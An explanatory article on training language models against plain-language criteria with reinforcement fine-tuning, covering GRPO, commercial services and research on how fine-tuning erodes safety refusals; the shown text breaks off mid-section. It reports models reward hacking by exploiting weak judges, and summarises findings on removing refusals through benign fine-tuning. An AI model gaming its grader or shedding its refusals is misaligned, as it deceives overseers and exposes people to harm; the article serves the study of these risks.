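# Training AI models on plain-language goals set by users: misuse risks and safeguards

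## What does it mean to train a model against a written criterion?

Training against a written criterion adapts a finished language model to a particular purpose. A customer describes in ordinary words what a good answer looks like. A second language model scores the first model's answers against that description, and a training program then adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to write a correct answer. Researchers developed the technique mainly for fields such as medicine, where the quality of an answer depends on many things and no simple program can check it. The technique works with any description that the second model can apply, including a description of harmful answers.

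A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token using numbers called weights, of which large models have many billions. Developers set the weights in a long first round of training on text, then train the model further to make it a usable assistant. In this later round they also train in safety behaviour, which consists of refusals and cautions, such as declining to explain how to make a nerve agent or telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. A provider may also put filters around a model, but the safety behaviour is stored in the same weights as grammar, arithmetic and everything else the model has learned.

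Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, which changes its weights. Anyone can download, run and fine-tune an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models or many of Alibaba's Qwen models. Customers can use a hosted model only through its provider's servers, so the provider has to run any fine-tuning for them and can see what they submit for it.

Unlike fine-tuning, an instruction in a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. A company can put "be polite and brief" at the top of every conversation and the model will mostly comply, but the effect ends when someone deletes the line. After fine-tuning, the behaviour persists without the instruction. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared, at intervals during training, the probabilities their model gave to its answers with and without the criterion in its prompt. The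 two drew closer for roughly as long as the answers were really improving, so in effect the training was moving the criterion into the weights. The bigger difference for safety is that a model may refuse an instruction, whereas fine-tuning can change the safety behaviour that makes it refuse.

In supervised fine-tuning, the older and simpler method, someone collects example questions with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers, a grader gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service that the company is now winding down, summarizes the cycle as sample, grade, update. The grader can be a short program, such as one that checks whether a sum is correct, or a judge model, which reads the customer's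 criterion and an answer and returns a score. Training against a written criterion is reinforcement fine-tuning with a judge model as the grader.

### The training loop

Most of the work described here uses an update method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. Whether a score of 0.6 is good depends on how hard the question was, so training needs an estimate of what score to expect. Proximal policy optimization, the method in common use before GRPO, trained a second model to make that estimate, about as large as the one being trained. GRPO drops the second model and instead draws several answers to the same question, then compares each answer's score with the group's average.

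Suppose a shop wants a model to answer customer emails, and its whole criterion is "A good reply is polite and brief." The training program takes a prompt, here an email asking where a late parcel is, and has the model write four replies. The judge model scores each between 0 and 1. The program then computes an advantage for each reply:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

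| Reply | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and rather curt | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| Three courteous paragraphs, explaining that the parcel will arrive on Thursday | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| One flat sentence with the courier's phone number | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| "So sorry about the delay! We're looking into it." | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.34 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224. (Programs that use the other common definition of standard deviation, which here divides by three instead of four, get advantages of 1.16 and 0.39 in size, in the same order.) The program adjusts the weights to make every token in the last two replies slightly more likely in that context and every token in the first two slightly less likely, with larger changes where the advantage is farther from zero. A cap on how much one update can change any token's probability keeps a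 single batch from changing the model too much. The program then moves to the next prompt. After many rounds, the model writes short, courteous replies without being asked to.

That calculation used only the four scores. Only the judge model received the text of the criterion. If the shop asked for long, formal replies instead, the judge would rank the four answers differently, some of the signs would flip, and the same code would train the model toward that style. The formula is the same whether the criterion is about manners or making weapons, so anyone who wants to know what a training job is for has to read the criterion or look at the answers.

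The formula also discards the absolute level of the scores. Scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 would have given the same four advantages. So a judge model can be far too harsh or generous and still train a model well, provided it gets the order and rough spacing of the scores right. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses this when it has a weak grader stand in for an expert on short stories. The grader needs to match the expert's advantages but not the expert's raw scores.

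Most versions of GRPO add a brake. Before training starts, the program keeps a frozen copy of the original model, and during training it subtracts a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the copy's. The quantity to maximise is then

average reward − β × drift from the original model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of expressing how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token as *q* − ln *q* − 1, where *q* is the original model's probability for the token divided by the new model's. If the two agree, *q* is 1 and the penalty is zero. If training has cut a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.25, *q* is 2 and the penalty is about 0.31.

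This penalty holds a model near its starting point, including its safety behaviour, but it is not a safety device. It measures how far the model drifts, regardless of direction, so it penalises a drift away from refusing as much as an equal drift away from using semicolons. It is also optional. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty, while *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04 and Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) set it at 0.01 in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*.

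### Written criteria compared with other rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested whether a written criterion trains a model better than simply asking a judge model how good an answer is. They took about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions and had a language model write a rubric for each one. A rubric is a criterion split into a checklist with a weight on every item. For a question about a patient with severe acidosis, one item requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, and another requires it to explain why doctors correct the imbalance only partly at first.

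The paper compares two ways of turning a checklist into a reward. In the first, the judge model ticks items off, and the reward is the weight of the ticked items divided by the total weight. In the second, the judge reads the whole list and gives a single mark out of ten. The second method did best overall. Compared with using marks from a judge that had no rubric, it improved results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with marking schemes written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

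A smaller experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench prompts held back for testing, compared the sources of the reward more directly.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers (supervised fine-tuning) | 20.4% |
| A judge's mark, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's mark for closeness to a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model that had no reference answer | 32.0% |
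| Rubrics by human experts | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model that had a reference answer | 35.9% |

Written criteria perform better, though a good part of their lead seems to come from the expert knowledge that went into writing them. Rubrics written without reference answers barely beat plain comparison with a reference answer. The main result also has a problem, because GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge both during training and in the main evaluation. Some of the same researchers later showed, in the work with Mahmoud, that models in training learn to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, so some of the 31% may come from exploiting those mistakes. The 7% is harder to explain this way, since a multiple-choice question has a right answer.

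Gunjal and colleagues also tested a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", applied to every question. It did worse than rubrics made for each question. Generic criteria miss what a particular question calls for. This is relevant to the customer with a single paragraph of instructions, because "polite and brief" is also a generic criterion.

OpenPipe's *RULER* offers some evidence that a general description can be enough. OpenPipe makes tools for training AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks. In RULER, the judge model sees all the attempts in a group side by side and scores them from 0 to 1 relative to one another, on the theory that ranking attempts is easier than scoring each one alone. GRPO uses only how the scores compare within a group, so their absolute level doesn't matter. RULER includes a general-purpose criterion, which customers can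 replace with a few lines of their own. The example in the documentation favours concise answers, penalises emojis and rewards citing sources. On three of four tasks, models trained with RULER slightly outperformed models trained with reward functions hand-built for the task. OpenPipe's launch post, *Show HN*, adds that on all four tasks the small trained models beat the best large model that was only prompted.

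These are a vendor's figures for its own product on four tasks, and the large models date from mid-2025. The two results conflict less than they appear to. The judge in the Scale AI study scored each answer on its own, while the judge in RULER compared answers with one another, which may make up for a vague criterion. Neither study tested this directly. The basic method is still in use. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026), from November, trains a small Qwen model on office-style tasks with GRPO, using a rubric for each task and a larger Qwen model as judge.

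### Where the reward runs out

If all four parcel replies had scored 0.5, every score would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. The standard deviation would also be zero, so Bhattarai and colleagues have their program set the advantage to zero to avoid the division. The model learns nothing from such a group, whether the replies are all perfect or all equally bad. OpenAI accordingly advises customers against reinforcement fine-tuning if their model scores at the very bottom or the very top of the scale.

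A large part of the appeal of written criteria is that they soften this limit. When four answers all fail a pass-or-fail check, they all score zero. A checklist can give one of them credit for stating the right conclusion and another for mentioning the right caveat, so the answers can be ranked and training can start. Bhattarai and colleagues used this kind of partial credit to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with rubrics drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model earned 71.7% of the available marks on questions held back from training, and it also improved on four reasoning tests unrelated to those documents.

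A worse problem is that the reward can keep rising while the answers don't improve. In the table of parcel replies, the top score went to a reply that gave the customer no information, and the reply with the delivery date got a negative advantage. The judge applied the criterion correctly, but the criterion didn't require replies to answer the question.

Researchers call this reward hacking: the model learns to score well without doing the job the score was meant to measure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and some noise, with the biases including preferences for length, flattery and answers that claim to be correct. Training raises the total, so if flattery is easier to increase than quality, flattery increases. There are also cruder hacks.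 In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) saw a model start answering most questions in Python code, whether or not code was useful, because the particular scoring model they used rewarded it.

Researchers can't measure true quality directly, so they use a better judge as a check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers with the training judge and with a stronger model from another family every 20 steps, and looks for the two sets of scores to diverge. If the training judge were merely generous, its scores would be higher by a constant amount, which wouldn't explain the stronger judge's scores falling while the training judge's rise.

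Mahmoud and colleagues did the most thorough version of this, with three leading models as the reference panel. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model. At each checkpoint they looked at the rubric items for which the model had newly gained credit, and counted the credit as wrong if the whole panel rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the share of wrong credit rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising.

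The judges made ordinary mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part item, reading into an answer a claim it didn't contain, or accepting an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required statement. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made them about seven times as often.

A stronger judge did not solve the parcel problem. When the panel compared answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained for medicine under the strong judge to the original on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel compared them without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics, because about 90% of their weight rewarded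 an answer for containing something, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving things out. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it can go wrong. They show only a correlation, they ran each configuration once, and their panel consists of models, although it agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with one another. But the reversal in the panel's preference is too large for these limitations to explain.

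### What "no data" means

Papers and product pages often describe training of this kind as needing no data, and they mean at least three different things by it.

When people say this kind of training needs no data, they usually mean it needs no labelled answers. The customer still supplies prompts, such as a few hundred old emails, but a judge model's scores replace the example answers that supervised fine-tuning would need. RULER needs no labelled answers. The Scale AI rubrics fit this description only partly, because the best of them drew on reference answers.

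Some researchers claim that a handful of prompts is enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem can match training on thousands, and explains that the model already had the ability and training only brought it out. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the experiment across more kinds of task and found that it works only where the model is already strong. Any modern model should already be strong at courtesy and brevity, so a few prompts should be enough to train for them, though both papers tested reasoning problems rather than traits like these.

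*Synthetic Data RL* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs no prompts from the customer, who supplies only a description of the task and of the form that questions and answers should take. A large model looks up relevant passages, writes questions with answers, and makes harder and easier variants. The system then keeps 500 questions, favouring those that the small model being trained solves occasionally but not reliably, since these produce the spread of scores that GRPO needs. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on them got 91.7% on a standard test of school mathematics, against 88.8% for Qwen's own instruction-trained version. Adding 100 human-written examples raised the score only to 92.1%.

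Kuba and colleagues did not use the large model. A single small Llama model alternated between writing difficult requests and answering them, and a separate scoring model supplied the reward. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons against its untrained version, where a third would mean no change. Ordinary GRPO with a real dataset got 40.9%. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) automates the whole job. Given a one-line description, an agent searches the web for suitable data, writes whatever else it needs, and delivers a fine-tuned model.

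All of these systems still use training examples. In Guo and colleagues' system, the customer submits only a description, and the system then generates 500 questions. OpenAI's guide says that a customer's training file must pass an automated screening before a job can run. A provider that offered training from a description alone would have only a paragraph of text to screen before the run, and would see the examples only if it checked for them during the run.

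## Who can do this today, and what do they still need?

As of December 2026, anyone who can program and pay by card can train an open-weight model against a written criterion. Ordinary customers now have almost no way to do this with a leading closed model, largely because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning to outside customers in 2025. The company offered it to verified organizations in a forum post, *Fine-tuning updates*, with a 50% discount for those that shared their datasets. The only model customers could train this way was o4-mini, a small reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers). VentureBeat reported that even independent developers could start a run fairly easily and cheaply. A customer uploaded one set of prompts for training and another for testing, then wrote a grader, which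 could be a page of instructions to a judge model. OpenAI suggested starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples.

Newcomers had about a year to use it. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers it was winding down all self-serve fine-tuning, and organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access immediately. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retirement dates, lists the later steps. On 2 July, OpenAI ended access for organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Everyone else can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

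Training against a criterion seems to have ended earlier. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and its guide lists no other model that supports reinforcement fine-tuning. Customers who still have access can use supervised fine-tuning, but OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with the versions customers have trained, on 14 January 2027. A company that fine-tunes one of them on the last possible day will have about a week to use the result, unless OpenAI agrees to sell it dedicated capacity.

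*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI gave developers its reasons: newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors, prompting has become cheaper and faster than training, and OpenAI sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. The notice OpenAI added on 8 May to its 2024 post, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, gives no reason. That post had mentioned automated safety tests on customers' models, but neither the notice nor the quoted email connects the closure with safety, and there is no other evidence of a safety motive. In the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money.

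The stated reason is believable, because OpenAI had sold fine-tuning partly as a way to set the structure and tone of answers, and a good model now needs only a prompt for that. But some demand remains. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI, tells Sawers that a few firms, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, with their own specialists and computing clusters. Most other companies, in Voss's view, now work on the prompts and tools around a model instead. Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells products to those other companies and so has a commercial interest in that account.

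### Closed models that customers can still train

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Foundry, and was still expanding reinforcement fine-tuning there weeks before OpenAI's notice. In June 2026 Microsoft's documentation listed o4-mini as open to all customers and GPT-5 as available by invitation. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) lists training among the areas updated in November.

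A Foundry customer supplies training and validation prompts and a single grader, which can combine several checks with a formula. One check might compare the answer with a reference, another might run a short Python program, and a third might use a judge model to score it. Microsoft is also testing, with selected customers, a grader that sends each answer to an outside server and gets a number back. The customer could then keep the criterion entirely on its own side.

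Microsoft (2026) advised customers in April to start with 10 to 100 samples and to put a disproportionate share of their effort into the grader. It also advised against reinforcement fine-tuning for style or tone, where a prompt or supervised fine-tuning works better. By that advice, the shop that wanted polite and brief replies should not use reinforcement fine-tuning.

Foundry pauses a job once training and grading together have cost $5,000. The customer can then use the latest version of the model or resume the job with no further limit. The pause protects customers from a surprise bill, but it doesn't stop anyone willing to pay more.

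Amazon built a simpler version for its own models. *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a service for developers without deep machine-learning expertise. They pick a base model (only Amazon's small Nova 2 Lite at launch) and either write a scoring program or give a judge model written instructions. Bedrock can convert stored logs of their past requests into training data, so a company that already runs a chatbot on Bedrock has its prompts ready. AWS reports an average accuracy gain of 66% over base models, but the figure is hard to interpret because AWS doesn't name the tasks behind it.

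None of these offers provides self-serve training of a current frontier model. The GPT-5 version on Foundry dates from August 2025. OpenAI will switch that version off in its own service on 11 December 2026 and is sending customers to GPT-6.1 Sol. Nova 2 Lite is closed but small. Sawers notes that in May Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon still offered it for Anthropic's Claude, but doesn't say which versions or whether customers could supply a reward. An enterprise with the right contacts may be able to get further than these public offers suggest, but an ordinary paying customer probably can't.

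### Renting the machinery for open-weight models

The choice is much wider with open-weight models, and the models are much larger. SageMaker, Amazon's platform for people who build models themselves, has a training mode in which a judge model scores answers using what AWS's *RFT* calls a "natural language reward prompt". AWS recommends it for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and tone, if the customer can describe what a good answer looks like. Microsoft gives the opposite advice on tone. The two are compatible, because a judge model can reward a tone, as RULER's penalty for emojis showed, but a line in a prompt is usually a cheaper way to get it.

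SageMaker comes with five ready-made templates for the judge, including one for grading against a rubric. Users still need more than a description of their goal, because every record in the dataset must contain a prompt and a reference judgment. A person or another model has to write the reference judgments, which AWS says are used to calibrate the judge.

Tinker leaves more of the work to the customer. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched it in October 2025 and ended the waiting list that December (Thinking Machines Lab, *Tinker*). The customer writes the training loop in ordinary code on their own computer, and Tinker runs the computationally heavy parts on its servers through four commands that generate the model's answers, compute how its weights should change, make the change, and save the result. According to Thinking Machines Lab's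 *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the service started with 14 Qwen and Llama models and has since added more than 20, including Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. The largest has about a trillion parameters (weights). Thinking Machines has also cut prices since the launch.

This design also changes what the provider can see. Bedrock customers submit the judge's instructions as part of the job, whereas Tinker customers compute the reward in their own code. Thinking Machines' servers still handle the prompts, the answers and the numbers that drive each update, but the customer doesn't have to send them the criterion and can run the judge model elsewhere.

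Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a similar division of labour for Qwen, GLM and Kimi models. The customer writes the loop and owns the trained model, and Together runs the hardware.

Customers with their own hardware need no training provider. *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (Anthony, 2026) describes OpenRL, which a Google team built to run the reinforcement loop on Kubernetes, a standard system for managing groups of computers. *GRPO fine-tuning on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Waters, 2026) shows developers how to train a small Qwen model to call software tools correctly. A program checks the answers in that tutorial, but a judge model could check them instead.

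### Starting from a description

All these routes require someone to prepare data and know roughly what to do with it. Since spring 2026, several companies have handed that work to AI agents.

Amazon added agent-run fine-tuning to SageMaker in May. The Decoder's *Amazon brings agentic fine-tuning to SageMaker* reports that a developer describes the use case in plain language, and the agent then recommends a training method, prepares the data, starts the job and delivers the code in an editable notebook. Its nine prebuilt skills cover the work from checking the dataset to deploying the finished model, and it works with Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Nova models. Developers can use Amazon's own agent, Kiro, or another, such as Claude Code.

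Salesforce's *SFR-VibeTrain* presents a prototype that runs inside Slack, the workplace chat program. It goes further because an agent also drafts the criterion, based on a complaint about the old model. In the main demonstration, a customer-retention agent is behaving badly and the user has an example of the failure but no labelled data. VibeTrain invents training scenarios, builds a simulator for the agent to practise in, sets up a judge model, runs the reinforcement training, tests the result and puts the new agent back into the same workspace. The user approves expensive or irreversible steps. Salesforce gives demonstrations but no measurements, so it's hard to tell how often the process works.

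*Pioneer Agent*, from the start-up Fastino Labs, does have measurements. The system uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to plan and carry out the work. Before any training, the agent sets aside test questions. It then assembles a small dataset, typically 100 to 200 examples for sorting text into categories and 500 to 3,000 for writing tasks, and trains at least two versions in parallel. If the best score is below 80%, it rebuilds the data. If the score is between 80% and 95%, it keeps the data and adjusts the training settings. Above 95%, it adds two or three examples for each remaining kind of mistake. If a change lowers the score, the agent goes back to the previous version. One training run of a Qwen or Llama model takes 10 to 30 minutes on Tinker.

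Given only a task description, *Pioneer Agent* raised scores above the untrained model's on all eight benchmarks, by 1.6 to 83.8 percentage points. The tasks included school mathematics, programming, summarizing news and spotting spam.

The large gains are somewhat less impressive than they look. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a small Llama model went from 5.3% to 72.6% over six rounds, and five more rounds brought no improvement. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so the starting model was failing to give answers in a usable form. Fastino used a version of Llama without the usual training to follow instructions. Learning the answer format took the model to 61.3%, which accounts for 56 of the 67 points gained. The rest came from training on worked reasoning, including some written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The agent also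 used the same test questions to choose between versions, which tends to inflate the winning version's score.

The claim that the agent needs "only a description" is also overstated. A typical instruction was to fine-tune a named model on a named public benchmark, and the agent then downloaded that benchmark's training data, which contained labelled examples people had already written. For a private task with no public dataset, the agent has a larger model write the examples, and the benchmark results provide little evidence of how well that works.

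*Pioneer Agent* also differs in method from the training loop described earlier. It mostly uses supervised fine-tuning, and on writing tasks a judge model only compares the finished versions.

General-purpose models can now do much of this without a dedicated product. In November Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small, which is meant partly for this kind of work. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) reports a single demonstration, chosen by the company, in which Inkling wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training recipes, fixed its errors and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. Fine-tuning lowered the Qwen model's prediction error on unseen data by about 15%.

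### How far "anyone" is true

| Route | Base models | Who writes the reward | Least data | Price or spending cap | Can the customer download the trained weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini, until October 2026 | Customer | Several dozen prompts suggested, plus a test set | Half price for sharing data, at launch | No |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini; GPT-5 by invitation (June 2026) | Customer | 10–100 samples suggested, plus a validation set | Pauses at $5,000, then no cap | No |
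| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite at launch | Customer, or a template | Logs of past requests will do | Charged by use | No |
| Amazon SageMaker | Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Nova | Customer, or a template | Prompts, each with a reference judgment | Charged by use | Open-weight models only |
| Tinker | Open-weight, 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters | Customer, in code | Up to the customer | Charged by use; $426 in one demonstration | Yes |
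| Together | Qwen, GLM, Kimi | Customer, in code | Up to the customer | Charged by use | Yes |
| Own hardware | Any open-weight model | Customer, in code | Up to the customer | Cost of the hardware | Already has them |
| *Pioneer Agent* | Small Qwen, Llama and GLiNER2 models | Agent chooses the measure of success | A description | Stops after 1,500 agent steps | Yes, for models trained on Tinker |
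| VibeTrain (prototype) | Models on Salesforce's training system | Agent proposes, user approves | A description of the problem | User approves costly steps | Deploys to the user's workspace |

Cost is a barrier for few people. A few hundred dollars can pay for a modest job on a small model, though training a trillion-parameter model costs far more, and reinforcement training adds the cost of every practice answer and every call to the judge. For closed models, getting an account is a bigger obstacle than cost, because OpenAI admits no new customers and Microsoft decides who may train GPT-5. Open-weight models require only an ordinary sign-up, and people with suitable hardware can train them without an account.

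Prompts are rarely scarce, because companies have logs and a large model can write a few hundred requests on almost any subject. It is harder to find prompts that the model being trained handles well only some of the time.

Lack of skill holds most people back, and it is also the barrier that agents are lowering fastest. Without an agent, a Tinker customer has to write a training loop and recognize when it is failing. Even on Foundry, where Microsoft supplies the loop, a mismatch between the field names in the data and those in the grader can make a job fail silently or score answers wrongly. A coding agent can handle most such problems, and Thinking Machines now writes some of Tinker's documentation specifically for coding agents. *Pioneer Agent* illustrates how much skill can matter, using Fastino's tests on deliberately noisy records of a model's past answers. Retraining on all the records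 made models worse by up to 43 points. The agent filtered the records, and its models held steady or improved in all seven tests.

An agent helps less when the description itself is wrong, as it was for the shop with the late parcel. Microsoft tells customers to inspect outputs throughout training to catch reward hacking. To do that, the shop needs knowledge of its business more than knowledge of machine learning.

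## Can a harmless-looking criterion weaken a model's safety behaviour?

Yes, fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the person training the model doesn't intend it and the training data is harmless. The best evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement fine-tuning seems to do less damage when it rewards correct maths or code. But a written criterion can also reward behaviour that a maths check doesn't, such as giving in to a customer or overselling a product.

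Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model on public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers received the highest harm score on 31.8% of the requests. Safety worsened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, whichever harmless dataset they used. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may have been forgetting its safety training, or that training purely for helpfulness may have conflicted with it.

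Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same effect. *RefusalGuard*, a paper from May 2026, reports that fine-tuning Gemma and Llama models on school mathematics still weakened their safety substantially, though less than harmful data did. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, before and after training on Alpaca. They trained either all of the model's weights or, with a cheaper method called LoRA, only a small set of added ones. For Llama 3.1 8B they found:

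| Training | Attack success rate | MMLU (general knowledge test) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The 75.4% is a poor guide to what a careful customer would see. The same training lowered the model's MMLU score by 14 points, and with 5,000 examples the score fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most customers would notice that. The last row is more worrying, because the model kept nearly all its knowledge while answering almost half of the harmful requests. The damage to safety also depends heavily on the model. A Qwen model of similar size, given the same LoRA training, went only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

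Repeated fine-tuning increases the risk to a model's safety behaviour. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan, 2026) describes the added risk as substantial in Mistral and Llama models trained on one harmless task after another (programming, German summaries, science questions).

### Why refusals break so easily

Safety-trained models tend to refuse in set phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that a Llama 2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful test requests. To test the effect of the opening alone, they made the version without safety training begin every answer with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A language model continues text, and text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on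 to give instructions.

Safety training seems to succeed by changing little more than the first few words of an answer. When Qi and colleagues compared models with and without safety training token by token on harmful answers, the probabilities differed far more at the start than later on. Ordinary safety training does little to change the later words, because people rarely write examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns back. The refusal therefore depends on a few opening words, and fine-tuning can shift those quickly. Qi and colleagues measured this shift for training on harmful data and inferred that harmless data works in a similar way.

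*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, whose effect has typically faded by then. Safety behaviour is therefore shallow at least partly because of how developers train models.

A model passes each token through a stack of layers. According to Guo and colleagues, the middle layers still detect a harmful request after fine-tuning, but the last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. They measured how strongly each layer favoured words of refusal and words of compliance. After training on 100 harmless examples, the refusal signal still rose through the later layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher.

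If the recognition survives, refusals should be easy to restore, and they were. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one fine-tuned Llama variant and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another, without further training. A third test is weaker evidence than it seems. Copying the final layer's state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lean towards refusal, but only the output step comes after that layer, so the copy would carry over the difference wherever in the network it arose.

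Earlier researchers had attributed the loss of safety behaviour to a few training examples that happen to change the weights in ways that conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict of that kind. The attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 examples chosen at random, so conflicting examples make the damage worse but aren't needed to cause it. All of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the largest models fail in the same way.

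*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) offers a different way to predict which harmless data is dangerous. Its training examples were innocent requests that a safety-trained model tends to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. Training on them made three models more willing to answer harmful requests too, provided the original reluctance was strong enough and the model couldn't fit the examples by learning a narrow surface cue. A pharmacy whose chatbot keeps refusing innocent questions about doses could create such a dataset by accident when it tries to train the chatbot to answer them.

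### Is reinforcement fine-tuning gentler?

Reinforcement fine-tuning may disturb a model less, because the model learns from its own answers rather than someone else's text. A side experiment at OpenAI provides some evidence for this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that five to ten steps of training on harmless human-written data could make GPT-4o slightly incoherent and occasionally malicious. The effect shrank when GPT-4o first reworded the human answers, often almost imperceptibly.

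In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards correct mathematical answers or working code. They compared six Qwen2.5 models trained this way, and two trained by imitation (supervised fine-tuning), with the original models. Across 1,418 harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points with verifiable rewards and rose by almost 25 points with supervised fine-tuning.

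The average makes reinforcement learning look slightly better than it should. The fall in harmful answers comes entirely from two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that had answered about 60% of the prompts harmfully before this training. In the other four runs, the share of harmful answers rose by roughly 0.6 to 4 percentage points. Still, the increase was much larger with supervised fine-tuning. For the same 32-billion-parameter chat model, the share rose from about 10% to 14% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and to 25% and 44% in two versions trained with supervised fine-tuning. Other teams had trained those two versions on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

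Cho and colleagues also give a proof that safety can survive this training completely, under one main assumption. The proof applies to training with the drift penalty, whose strength is β. The best possible solution reweights the original model's answers:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

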